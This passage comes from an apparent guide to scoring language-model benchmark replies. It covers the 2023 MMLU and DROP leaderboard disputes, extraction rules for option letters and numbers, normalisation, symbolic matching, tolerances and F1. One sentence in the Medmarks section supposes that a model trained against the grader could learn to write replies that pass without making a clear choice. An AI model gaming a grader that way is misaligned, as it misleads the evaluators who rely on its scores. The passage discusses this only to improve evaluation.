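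*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also argues that comparing probabilities reduces the influence of the order and phrasing of the options. But when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options of each opinion question ten times, five of the six models were more consistent in their written choices than in their most probable letters. The effect could be smaller in mathematics, where questions have a correct answer that can keep a model's choice stable. Still, it is not safe to assume that comparing probabilities removes order effects.

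### The MMLU dispute of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that LLaMA's MMLU scores were far below those in the LLaMA paper. The leaderboard ran EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness, while the LLaMA team had adapted code from MMLU's creators at Berkeley. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared these two implementations with a third, from Stanford's HELM benchmark.

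All three normally put five solved examples before each question. Their prompts differed slightly. The Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices:", and only the original omitted the label "Question:". The larger difference was in what the programs compared:

- The original implementation compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D.
- HELM let the model generate an answer and checked whether it was the correct letter.
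- The Harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of a letter and the option's text.

Hugging Face illustrated the difference between the original implementation and HELM with a question where the model's most probable next word was "Zygote", but the correct letter was the most probable of the four answer letters. The original implementation would mark the model correct, while HELM would not.

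| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | Harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama 7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Scores from the original implementation, which used probabilities, and HELM, which used generated text, never differed by more than 2.4 points. Because the prompt included five examples, the models presumably began their replies with a letter nearly every time, so cases like "Zygote" were rare.

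The Harness lowered the score of LLaMA 65B by 15 points and raised that of Falcon 7B by almost 10. Falcon 40B ranked first under the Harness and third under the other implementations. The weakest models may have been unable to connect an answer to its letter, which left them near the 25 percent expected from guessing, but still able to recognise some correct answers from their text. This would explain why their scores rose, but the comparison does not test it, and the differences in the prompts may have contributed.

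The dispute ended when volunteers and the Harness's developers changed its MMLU code to match the original code, and Hugging Face began to rerun the leaderboard. This made the scores comparable with published ones, but it did not establish that comparing letters is the best measure. Hugging Face noted that restricting the model to four answers might help weaker models too much.

### Differences between the routes on newer models

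The same kind of discrepancy can still arise within one harness. Verma scored Qwen3-14B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways.

| Set-up | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Generated reply, chat template, no examples | 77.2 |
| Generated reply, chat template, five examples | 75.2 |
| Option probabilities, no chat template, five examples | 75.8 |
| Option probabilities at the first position after a chat template | 21.1 |

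The three compatible set-ups give scores within 2 points of each other, so option probabilities work for this model when the prompt leads straight to a letter. With the chat template, the letter did not reliably come at the first position of the model's turn. The program still read the answer from that position, and the resulting score was slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. A score near that level is likely if the letter the program picks is unrelated to the model's choice.

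The size of the problem depends on the model. When Verma repeated the comparison between generated replies and option probabilities using a chat template, the gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. The experiment did not isolate the reason, but Verma suggests several possibilities, including where each template places the answer and how the model's tokeniser splits the letters. Many tokenisers treat "B" and "B" with a space before it as different tokens, and a program that looks up the wrong one gets a meaningless probability.

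A gap of 12.6 points is harder to notice than one of 56. Subtracting the same allowance for every model would not correct it, because an allowance that was right for Llama would give Mistral 11 points too many.

Which scoring method gives the higher score can also vary. On RedSage-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* compared scoring by option probabilities with three ways of reading the same generated replies. The strictest requires the whole reply to be the correct letter, the next requires the reply to begin with it, and the third searches the text with a regular expression.

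| Model | Whole reply | Beginning of reply | Pattern search | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7 | 90.7 | 90.2 | Not available |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 86.6 | 86.6 | 85.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.3 | 85.8 | 85.1 | 84.8 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Primus-Merged-8B | 0.3 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.1 | 45.6 | 45.7 | 86.6 |

Primus-Merged usually gives the letter and then continues in prose, so its score rises from 0.3 to 80.0 percent when the whole reply no longer has to be a letter. The reading rule barely changes the scores of GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6. Requiring the whole reply to be a letter would place RedSage-Qwen3 about 50 points behind Llama-3.3, although the two are level under either of the other rules.

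Scores from option probabilities are close to those from the pattern search for most of the eight open-weight models in the audit, with a median gap of 2.8 points. But using option probabilities raises Gemma-4's score by 41 points and lowers Qwen3.6's by 27. Qwen3.6 writes a reasoning block before its answer, so the probabilities may be read before it has worked out its choice. Gemma-4 often wrote unusable text under the audited prompts. On another benchmark, it copied the placeholder "ANSWER: X" in 404 of 500 replies, and the probabilities may have recovered choices that were missing from replies like these.

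However, the method that gives a model the higher score can change with the benchmark. On the audit's 100 computer-security questions from MMLU, Qwen3.6 scored 80 percent with option probabilities and 57 percent with generated replies, but on RedSage-Bench it scored higher with generated replies. An evaluator therefore has to check the scoring method for each combination of model and benchmark. Reading a few dozen replies is enough to reveal a serious mismatch, because it shows whether they begin with an option letter. If they don't, the evaluator should score the generated text.

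### Agreement with human readers

Molfese and colleagues compared both automatic methods with human readers, because comparing the methods only with each other would not show which one is right. They ran eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters under four prompt settings, and annotators labelled the choice in 1,000 of the replies. The extractor was a list of 18 regular expressions. The table shows agreement with the human labels, where 100 is perfect.

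| Prompt | Regular expressions | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| With a format instruction | 97.9 | 94.1 |
| Without a format instruction | 90.7 | 74.7 |
| Chain of thought | 84.3 | – |

A format instruction helped both methods, but option probabilities depended on it much more. This fits the explanation that option probabilities fail when the reply opens with a word instead of an option letter, since a model is less likely to start with a letter when it has no format instruction. With chain of thought, even using 18 patterns to find the answer left enough disagreement to reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

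These results favour strict format instructions for extraction, but on science questions the models scored better when they could reply freely, presumably because they used the space to reason. This effect is related to the format tax. The marked last line suggested earlier avoids most of this conflict, provided that the model writes it and the extractor reads only that line.

The models in this study were small, and larger ones generally, but not always, follow format instructions better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests of medical benchmarks, even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt asked for a concise answer.

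### Replies that are hard to read

Before writing patterns, an evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a choice. Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues (2026) published their annotators' guidelines in *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options*. Under these guidelines, a reply counts as a choice only if it unambiguously identifies exactly one option. Part of an option's text is enough if no other option shares it, but a loose paraphrase with no label is not.

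The next table applies these guidelines to invented replies to the duck question and compares the results with those of a simple extractor, which takes the first standalone letter from A to D.

| Difficulty | Reply | Choice under the guidelines | First letter found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and text disagree | `A. $18` | None | A |
| Several letters, no decision | `It could be B or C.` | None | B |
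| Several letters, one decision | `C counts the eggs she eats, so I choose B.` | B | C |
| Negation | `The answer is not C.` | None | C |
| Option text alone | `$18` | B | Missed |
| Refusal | `I cannot help with that.` | None | Missed |
| The word "A" | `A careful count gives nine eggs.` | None | A |

The simple extractor gets only the refusal right. Taking the last letter instead would work for the reply that ends with "so I choose B", but it would extract C from "B is correct, not C".

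The reply `A. $18` is the most debatable case. The model seems to have calculated the right amount but attached the wrong label. Stroligo and colleagues treat such a reply as making no choice, while the Medmarks grader marks a wrong letter with the correct text as incorrect. The model gets no credit either way, but these replies are worth recording separately from ordinary wrong answers. If there are many, the model may have trouble with the labels rather than the questions. Asking it to reply with the option's text would test that.

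A question can also have several correct letters. SecEval, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, has 927 questions with more than one correct option. For these, the extractor has to return a set such as AD, because a rule that keeps only one letter would fail on all of them. Eight models gave a single letter on 10 to 33 percent of these questions, partly because some were worded as if they had only one answer.

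False acceptances are more common with letters than with numbers, because a letter picked from the wrong place is right about once in k times, where k is the number of options. If the extractor returns an unrelated letter for a share u of the replies, and reads the rest correctly, then

**measured accuracy = (1 − u)·a + u/k**

A model with a true accuracy of 80 percent on four-option questions scores 69 percent if the extractor misreads a fifth of its replies and assigns them random letters. It scores 64 percent if the extractor records those replies as misses instead. The lower score is more useful because the misses appear in the log, where someone can read them, whereas always returning a letter hides the extraction failures.

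*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* documents two extraction errors. On one task, Primus-Merged gave an explanation or repeated the list of options instead of choosing one in 950 of 1,072 replies. The extractor took the first letter it found, which was A whenever the reply began with the list, regardless of what followed. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 percent on SecEval without answering any questions. The benchmark's cap of five tokens was below the provider's minimum, so every request returned an error message, and the extractor found a few correct letters in those messages. With a cap of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4 percent.

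### The Medmarks grading function

Medmarks, a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, grades multiple-choice replies with one function. Warner and colleagues wrote this function after noticing that models, especially small ones and those with further medical training, lost marks for correct choices written in an unexpected format. The function accepts the option's letter or number, its exact text, or both.

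The function first removes leftover reasoning and other known extra text, and evens out capitals, punctuation and spaces. It then tries a series of rules, from the most reliable to the least:

1. The reply consists only of the option letter.
2. The letter comes directly before the option's text.
3. The answer follows a phrase such as "the answer is", "in conclusion" or "best supported".
4. The letter appears near the end of the reply, with no negation such as "not C" or "C is incorrect".
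5. The exact text of the option appears in the first or last sentence, with no negation nearby.

Applied to the duck question, where the reference answer is B, the rules should work like this:

| Reply | What decides the mark | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| `(b)` | Rule 1, after normalisation | Correct |
| `B. $18` | Rule 2 | Correct |
| `Nine eggs are left, so the answer is B` | Rule 3 | Correct |
| `C is incorrect because it counts the eggs she eats. That leaves B.` | Rule 4 | Correct |
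| `Janet makes $18 per day.` | Rule 5 | Correct |
| `A. $18` | Wrong letter with the correct text | Wrong |
| A long paragraph that names B only in the middle | No rule applies | Wrong |

The function tries the strict rules first and uses the later ones only when the strict rules find no answer, because the later rules are more likely to make mistakes. A reply that consists of a single letter is hard to misread, but a letter near the end of a long reply might belong to an option that the model was rejecting.

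Searching only certain parts of the reply is a compromise. If the function searched the whole text, it would accept the paragraph that names B in the middle, but also replies that mention B in passing and then choose something else. Warner and colleagues list the paragraph as a known false rejection. They also expect that training a model with this function as its reward would reveal more gaps, since the model could learn to write replies that pass without making a clear choice.

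The negation rules and answer phrases are specific to English, so an evaluator who uses such a function for another language needs to rewrite both. Otherwise, the function can miss almost all the replies, as an extractor did with Gemma-3-4B's Korean replies in the earlier example.

### Mapping free text to questionnaire options

A trained classifier is a possible alternative to patterns, which can become long and brittle. Stroligo and colleagues compared several classifiers with a simple rule, using replies to three sets of questions. One set was the Regulatory Focus Questionnaire, a psychological survey with options from "1. never or seldom" to "5. very often", in which options 2 and 4 are numbers without labels. The other two came from ARC and MMLU-Pro and had two to ten options per question.

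The rule splits each option into its label and its text, such as "3" and "sometimes", and searches the reply for both. Each part it finds adds a fraction of a point, up to one point per option, and the option with the most points wins. If no option scores or two are tied, the rule returns no choice. "Sometimes 3" gives option 3 a full point. "1. sometimes" contains the label of option 1 and the text of option 3, so the two options tie if labels and text count equally.

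The classifiers were small language models, based mainly on RoBERTa, that estimated whether a reply matched each option in turn. They were trained on about 35,000 examples, most of them made by inserting options into sentence templates.

| Replies to | Rule, accuracy (%) | Best trained classifier, accuracy (%) | Replies with no valid choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory Focus Questionnaire | 96 | 90 | 10 |
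| ARC | 90 | 88 | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74 | 65 | 22 |

The simple rule did best on all three sets, even though three of the four classifier designs had an advantage because the researchers chose their "no choice" threshold on the same replies they used for testing. Changing the training data or the underlying model brought some classifiers closer to the rule, but none outperformed it.

Wang and colleagues reached the opposite result with replies to a different opinion survey. String matching identified 55 percent of the choices, while a fine-tuned Mistral-7B identified 99 percent. With only 80 labelled replies for training, it still reached 96 percent. The training data probably explain much of the difference. That classifier learned from real replies by the models it was going to read, whereas the ones in the questionnaire study learned mostly from templates. It was also a far larger model.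 Labelling a small sample of real replies may therefore be worth more than generating thousands of artificial ones. (Molfese and colleagues found that language models used as extractors make systematic errors on adversarial examples, so they need testing as well.)

The rule's poor accuracy on MMLU-Pro may be due more to the prompt than to the options. The prompts for the other two sets told the model to answer using only the options provided, while the MMLU-Pro prompt contained just the question, the options and the word "Answer:". Gemini 3 Pro's replies averaged 6 tokens on ARC and 86 on MMLU-Pro, and the rule's accuracy on them fell from 100 to 74 percent. Adding a similar instruction to the MMLU-Pro prompt might have prevented much of this drop.

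Human annotators also had trouble with the MMLU-Pro replies, disagreeing on about a fifth of them, compared with 4 percent for ARC and 1 percent for the questionnaire. Stroligo and colleagues discarded the disputed replies before testing, so the rule would probably do worse on a complete set. When two careful readers can't agree on what a model chose, no extractor can be reliably right, so the evaluator should change the prompt rather than add patterns to the extractor.

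### Counting the replies with no choice

Some replies will remain unreadable under any rule. Harnesses normally count these misses as wrong, but some leave them out, so that accuracy becomes the share of correct answers among readable replies only. If m is the miss rate, the two figures are related by

**accuracy over all replies = (1 − m) × accuracy over readable replies**

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* calculated both for the multiple-choice part of CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber threats. The last column follows from the formula.

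| Model | Readable replies only (%) | All replies (%) | Miss rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 74.9 | 67.2 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.2 | 60.4 | 14 |
| RedSage-Qwen3-8B | 67.6 | 49.8 | 26 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.1 | 24.7 | 63 |

The four models score similarly when unreadable replies are left out, but Llama-3.3 falls more than 40 points behind Qwen3.6 when they are counted as wrong. Leaving them out assumes that a model would have been right as often in those replies as in its readable ones, which is doubtful if it tends to ramble on hard questions. It can also give a high score to a model that rarely answers. In the same benchmark's task of matching software flaws to categories, Gemma-4 gave readable answers to only two of 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the official script reported 100 percent accuracy.

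Counting misses as wrong is the safer default, because a model can't raise its score by failing to answer. But Llama-3.3 had a miss rate of 63 percent, so its accuracy of 24.7 percent mostly measures how well the prompt and the extractor suited it. The remedy is to fix the prompt or the extractor and score the model again, and to publish the miss rate beside the accuracy so readers can see whether this was done.

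## Matching numbers and short phrases to the reference answer

A multiple-choice extractor only has to find one of a few letters, but a worked reply to an arithmetic question may contain a dozen numbers. The correct number can still differ from the reference answer in its commas, units or rounding, and short phrases vary even more.

### Three extractors on the same replies

Verma isolated the effect of extraction by scoring the same model outputs with three extractors. Qwen3-8B produced these outputs by answering the 1,319 GSM8K test questions once, with a cap of 512 tokens.

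| Extractor | Replies scored as correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37 |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87 |
| Loose phrase rule | 720 | 54.59 |

The marker rule works only if the model puts its final value directly after `####`. Some replies continued past the marker or gave the final value later, and the last-number rule recovered such answers.

The loose rule looks for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation, and takes the last number only if it finds none of these. It allows more wordings than the marker rule but found far fewer correct answers, because its patterns also matched intermediate steps. On the duck question, a rule like this could return 9 from "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" instead of the correct answer, 18.

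Taking the last number as the answer worked best here, but it fails when a model keeps writing after it answers. *zip2zip++* (2026), which trains models to read and write compressed text, reports GSM8K scores for an ordinary, uncompressed version of the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium. The model scored 66 percent with the marker rule and 49 percent with the last-number rule. In 275 of its 1,319 replies, it answered correctly and then wrote an unrelated new problem, so the last number had nothing to do with the question.

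The researchers settled on a combined rule that takes the number after the marker, or the last number if there is no marker. Under this rule, the uncompressed model scored 70 percent, and its two compressed versions scored 51 and 69 percent. No other model's score differed by more than half a point from its score using the last number alone. With the last number alone, the uncompressed model would have ranked below both compressed versions instead of first.

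For the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, the marker rule caused the distortion. The uncompressed version scored 37 percent with the marker rule and 75 percent with the combined one, while the better of the compressed versions scored 22 and 68 percent. Compressed models rarely wrote the marker even when they had the right answer, so the marker rule increased the apparent drop in score from compression from 7 points to 15.

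A similar problem affected *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026), which compares ways of compressing the intermediate results that a model stores while it generates text. One method's advantage over its rival depended on the rule used to extract answers. It had the advantage under a strict rule that required the phrase "The answer is", but that rule extracted no number from 227 of the method's 1,119 replies and 256 of its rival's. The last-number rule extracted a number from all but one reply, although some of those numbers may have been intermediate values.

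Many evaluations try several patterns in order, as the Medmarks function does for option letters. *INTACT* (2026) looks for a number after the marker, then after "answer is", then in a box, and finally takes the last number. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) uses the last box or, if there is none, the last number in the final 160 characters, which excludes most of the working. Verma's loose extractor also tried patterns in order, but it tried the unreliable ones first.

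The second cascade compares only the first number in the box with the first number in the reference answer. It correctly matches a reply of 336 to 336°, but it would also accept 3/5 when the reference is 3/4. It therefore suits benchmarks whose answers are single whole numbers but fails on those with fractions.

### Normalising numbers

Each step of normalisation can also remove a difference that should count, as these invented examples show.

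| Difference | Reply | Reference | Usual step | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands separator | `1,250` | `1250` | Delete commas | `3,14`, written with a decimal comma, becomes `314` |
| Currency | `$18` | `18` | Delete currency signs | `€18` matches an answer in dollars |
| Unit | `2.5 km` | `2.5` | Delete unit names | `2.5 cm` matches too |
| Percentage | `25%` | `0.25` | Divide by 100 if there is a percent sign | `25%` fails if the file stores the answer as `25` |
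| Fraction | `3/8` | `0.375` | Calculate the value | `1/3` and `0.333` still differ |
| Rounding | `4.67` | `4.6667` | Round both to two decimals | `0.001` and `0.004` both become `0.00` |

Percentages are hard to match because benchmark files store them in different forms, such as 25 or 0.25 for 25%. A matcher could accept the reply's value, that value times 100, or that value divided by 100. This would handle both forms, but it would also accept 50% when the correct answer is 0.5%. It is safer to store every percentage in one form and name that form in the question.

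Rounding both numbers before comparing them can also separate close values while matching ones that are further apart. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (2026) rounds to two decimal places for the numerical questions in VideoMMMU, a video benchmark. Under that rule, 1.0049 and 1.0051 count as different because they round to 1.00 and 1.01. But 1.0051 and 1.0149 count as the same because both round to 1.01. Checking whether the difference between the numbers is within a tolerance avoids this problem.

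A benchmark can either convert units or require a specific one. *RSLiveBench-UAV* (2026), a benchmark on aerial images, requires vehicle dimensions in millimetres and never infers the unit from the size of the number. A reply of 4.5 for a vehicle 4,500 millimetres long scores zero, even though the figure is correct in metres. Counts must contain only digits, so "12 cars" also scores zero. These rules are predictable, but they mean the score partly measures whether a model follows the format instruction.

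Simple punctuation causes surprisingly many false rejections. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four mathematics matchers with 4,990 reference answers. Xin rewrote the answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop or writing a fraction differently, and checked whether each matcher still accepted them. Any rejection was therefore an error, so nobody had to label replies by hand.

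| Matcher | Equivalent rewrites accepted (%) | No verdict (%) | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2 | 0 | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Cascade of text, numeric and symbolic comparison | 87.3 | 12.7 | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX | 79.9 | 0 | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8 | 0 | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

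Math-Verify is a library from Hugging Face, which used it in 2025 to re-score its leaderboard. The last two rows show two settings of that library, which disagreed on 49.9 percent of the rewrites. A paper that names the library but not the setting therefore omits a detail that can change its scores.

The cascade was never wrong when it returned a verdict. It failed only on answers it could not process, including every unreduced fraction, such as 12/36 for 1/3. A harness that records these failures as wrong answers hides a software fault. A matcher that crashes needs a better parser, while one that rejects "18." needs a line of code to remove the full stop.

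These percentages do not estimate how many marks a model would lose, because some rewrites are more common than others in real replies. Xin also tested each matcher only on the kinds of rewrite it was supposed to handle, so the rows cover somewhat different inputs. The text normaliser's lead also depends on about 2,000 artificial reference answers. Without them, it accepted 87.8 percent, against 88.3 percent for the cascade.

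### Comparing mathematical expressions

No amount of tidying will turn the text of 1/√2 into that of √2/2, although the two are equal. A symbolic matcher reads both answers as mathematics. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition problems, describes the steps:

1. Remove the box, units, extra spaces and thousands separators, and expand typesetting shorthand such as `\frac12`.
2. Parse both answers with SymPy, a Python library for algebra. Parsing converts the text into a structure of operations, so √2/2 becomes a division of a square root by 2.
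3. Subtract one expression from the other and simplify the result.
4. Accept the reply if the difference is 0. Reject it if parsing fails or the comparison takes more than five seconds.

In the example above, SymPy can rewrite 1/√2 as √2/2, and √2/2 − √2/2 = 0. The same method shows that sin²θ + cos²θ equals 1.

A rejection is less trustworthy than an acceptance, because the program may have failed to read or simplify a correct answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) lists several cases. SymPy did not match `-4n\mathrm{i}` with `-4in`, which differ only in the order of the symbols and the typeface of the imaginary unit. It also failed when the reply used a different letter for a variable, and when the reference answer began with the words "The generating function is".

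An alternative is to substitute numbers for the variables. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) uses this method to check steps in a model's reasoning, following a grading procedure from the mathematics benchmark ASyMOB. To compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, the program might try x = 0.7 and get 2.89 for both. It repeats this with other values and accepts the pair if the results always agree within a small tolerance.

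Numerical agreement is strong evidence that two expressions are equal, but it does not prove it. For example, sin(πx) is 0 for every whole number x, so a program that tried only whole numbers would accept 0 as an equivalent answer. Testing random values with several decimals makes such coincidences very unlikely. The program must also avoid points where an expression is undefined, such as x = 1 in 1/(x − 1).

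Checking for equivalence can also be too lenient. On the duck question, `(16-3-4)*2` equals 18, so a symbolic matcher would accept a reply that sets out the calculation without doing it. If the question asks for a single number or a fraction in lowest terms, the program has to check the answer's form separately.

Some benchmarks avoid difficult comparisons by limiting the types of answers they use. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) notes that FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, uses only numbers and objects that SymPy can represent. The paper objects that this narrows the range of problems and still leaves the scoring sensitive to small formatting errors. The first objection is strong for a benchmark meant to cover all of mathematics, but a benchmark that tests calculation loses little from the restriction, and its scores become easier to reproduce.

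### How much error to allow

Measured and rounded quantities need a tolerance. With ŷ for the reply and y for the reference answer, the two basic kinds are:

**absolute tolerance: |ŷ − y| ≤ t**

**relative tolerance: |ŷ − y| / |y| ≤ t**

An absolute tolerance allows the same error for every question, while a relative one allows more error for larger answers. The next table shows which replies three common settings would accept.

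| Reference answer | Absolute, 0.01 | Relative, 0.01% | Relative, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.004 | Up to 0.014, including 0 | 0.0039996 to 0.0040004 | 0.0038 to 0.0042 |
| Price of 18 dollars | 17.99 to 18.01 | 17.9982 to 18.0018 | 17.10 to 18.90 |
| Year 1912 | Only 1912 | Only 1912 | 1817 to 2007 |
| Count of 25,000 people | Only 25,000 | 24,998 to 25,002 | 23,750 to 26,250 |

The first row shows the weakness of an absolute tolerance. A difference of 0.01 is trivial for a price but larger than the answer itself when the answer is a small probability. A relative tolerance is undefined when the reference answer is 0, because the formula divides by zero. A matcher can combine the two by accepting any difference up to the larger of a very small absolute limit and t·|y|.

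A relative tolerance of 5 percent suits physical estimates but not years, because the precision expected for a year does not depend on the size of the number. Even a strict relative tolerance accepts wrong answers when counts are large. The cascade in Xin's test, which allowed a relative error of 0.01 percent, rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. Its false acceptance rate was 16 percent across all sizes, but this average hides the threshold. The other three matchers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

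Scoring programs can have the same fault even after a careful audit. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports that its scoring programs made only three false acceptances in 800 cases, but two of these were circuit outputs that differed from the reference by one unit. The remedy is to set a separate tolerance for each question or type of question, and to require exact equality for counts, years and identifiers.

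For other quantities, the tolerance should depend on the precision the question requests. If a question asks for three significant figures, a matcher can accept answers that agree to three figures, with a small allowance for rounding during the calculation. A wider tolerance may make little difference, as in the environmental-science study described earlier.

### Mean relative accuracy

A single tolerance gives full marks to an estimate just inside the limit and none to one just outside. For questions about distances, sizes and counts in videos, *Thinking in Space* (2024), the paper that introduced VSI-Bench, instead averages over ten limits. It calls the result mean relative accuracy:

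**MRA = (1/10) × Σ [1 if |ŷ − y| / y < 1 − θ, otherwise 0], for θ = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95**

The ten limits on the relative error are 50, 45, 40 and so on down to 5 percent. If the reference is 10 metres and the model replies 8.8, the error is 12 percent. The reply passes the eight limits from 50 to 15 percent and fails those of 10 and 5 percent, so it scores 0.8.

*RSLiveBench-UAV* uses the same limits but also accepts errors equal to a limit ("≤" instead of "<"). The table compares the two versions for a reference answer of 10.

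| Reply | Relative error | Score with "<" | Score with "≤" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 | 3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 8.8 | 12% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 880 | 8,700% | 0 | 0 |

The last reply could be the same estimate as 8.8, but in centimetres. Mean relative accuracy takes off little for a small error in the estimate but gives a score of 0 for a wrong unit, so the question has to name the unit. According to *CORA* (2026), which tests a method on part of VSI-Bench, a reply that the program cannot read as a number also scores 0.

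The choice between "<" and "≤" matters most for counts, whose errors often fall exactly on a limit. If there are 20 cars and the model replies 21, the error is exactly 5 percent. The reply scores 0.9 with "<", as in the original definition, and full marks with "≤". Computers also store most decimals inexactly, so rounding can determine whether a borderline reply passes. *RSLiveBench-UAV* avoids this rounding problem for counts by comparing whole numbers. A reply passes limit k, for k from 1 to 10, if 100 times its error is at most 5k times the reference.

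Even under the original definition, a count that is off by one gets full marks once the reference reaches 21. The measure is strict for small counts, where an answer of 3 scores zero if the reference is 2. Studies of whether a model counts correctly should therefore report exact accuracy too. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025) reports the share of exact answers and the average relative error separately for a counting benchmark.

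Mean relative accuracy can also give the same score to very different models. A model that is exactly right on half of the questions and too far off to earn credit on the rest scores 0.5, and so does one that is always 26 percent off. VSI-Bench's overall score averages four numerical tasks with four multiple-choice tasks, where 0.5 means that half of the answers were right. *ReVSI* (2026), a rebuilt version of the benchmark, keeps the formula, so these points apply to its results too.

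### Exact match, aliases and word overlap

Short phrases can't be scored by their numerical distance from the reference answer. Even if exact match ignores capitals, punctuation and articles, the reply "The Eiffel Tower in Paris" scores 0 against the reference "Eiffel Tower" because it adds "in Paris".

One remedy is to store several accepted answers, or aliases, for each question. *CORA* reports results on ScanQA and SQA3D, two benchmarks about 3D scenes, where a reply counts as correct if it exactly matches any of the reference answers. Aliases work well for names with a few common forms, such as "New York City", "New York" and "NYC". They cannot cover every sentence that might contain the name, so the prompt still needs an instruction to give only the name.

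The other common remedy gives partial credit for shared words. It uses two shares:

**precision = shared words / words in the reply**

**recall = shared words / words in the reference answer**

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Once the program removes the article, "Eiffel Tower in Paris" has four words, two of which are in the reference. Precision is 2/4, recall is 2/2 and F1 is 0.67. If the program kept the article, precision would be 2/5 and F1 would fall to 0.57. When a question has several aliases, the program can calculate F1 for each and keep the highest.

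| Reply | Accepted answers | Exact match | F1 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `The Eiffel Tower in Paris` | `Eiffel Tower` | 0 | 0.67 | Yes |
| `Battle of Agincourt` | `Battle of Hastings` | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| `not Paris` | `Paris` | 0 | 0.67 | No |
| `It was built in 1889` | `1889` | 0 | 0.33 | Yes |
| `NYC` | `New York City` | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| `NYC` | `New York City`, `NYC` | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The first three replies get the same F1, although only one is right, so no cut-off can separate it from the other two. F1 also favours short answers. The correct sentence about 1889 scores half as much as the wrong battle, and a model that answers in sentences will score lower than an equally accurate one that gives only names. Word overlap also doesn't account for differences in precision. "The 15th century" and "Around 1427", the pair from the question about the Azores, share no words and score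 0.

An average F1 of 0.60 does not mean that 60 percent of the answers were right. F1 is still useful for answers that list several items, where a partly correct reply deserves partial credit. For single names and facts, exact match with a good list of aliases is easier to interpret, and any remaining false rejections are easy to find by reading the rejected replies.

### The DROP case of 2023

DROP is a benchmark of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage. Hugging Face added it to the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023, and most models scored below 10 out of 100 on F1, including some that did well on everything else. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, an article about the investigation that followed, traces the low scores to how the harness normalised numbers and ended replies.

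The article works through a reply that began with the correct answer, 10. After a blank line, the model went on to write a new passage about the 2011 census. The program handled it as follows:

1. It split the text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break did not count as a separator, so "10" and the next word, "Passage:", stayed together as one piece.
2. It removed punctuation, including the colon.
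3. It rewrote every piece that was a number as a decimal. The reference answer became `10.0`, but the reply's first piece also contained a word, so its 10 stayed as it was.
4. It separated the remaining words and compared the two sets. The reply's set contained `10` and the reference set contained `10.0`, so they had nothing in common and F1 was 0.

The second fault was a stopping rule that ended each reply at the first full stop, even when it was a decimal point. If a model started to write 12.25, the harness cut it off at 12. Among five models examined more closely, none got a correct result on any question with a decimal answer.

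The same rule lowered the scores of models that imitated the solved examples in the prompt. They gave the answer, then began another question on a new line, and every extra word up to the first full stop reduced precision. If a one-word answer is followed by 19 other words, precision is 1/20 and F1 is below 0.10, even when the number matches. The rule penalised better models most because they were more likely to copy the pattern of the examples.

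As a test, Hugging Face cut the saved replies at the first line break and recalculated the scores. The scores now correlated with the models' results on other benchmarks, which supports the diagnosis. But cutting the replies could not restore the missing decimals. In about 10 percent of cases, the reference was a decimal and the reply matched it up to the decimal point. Many other replies ended in a number that the rule might have cut short.

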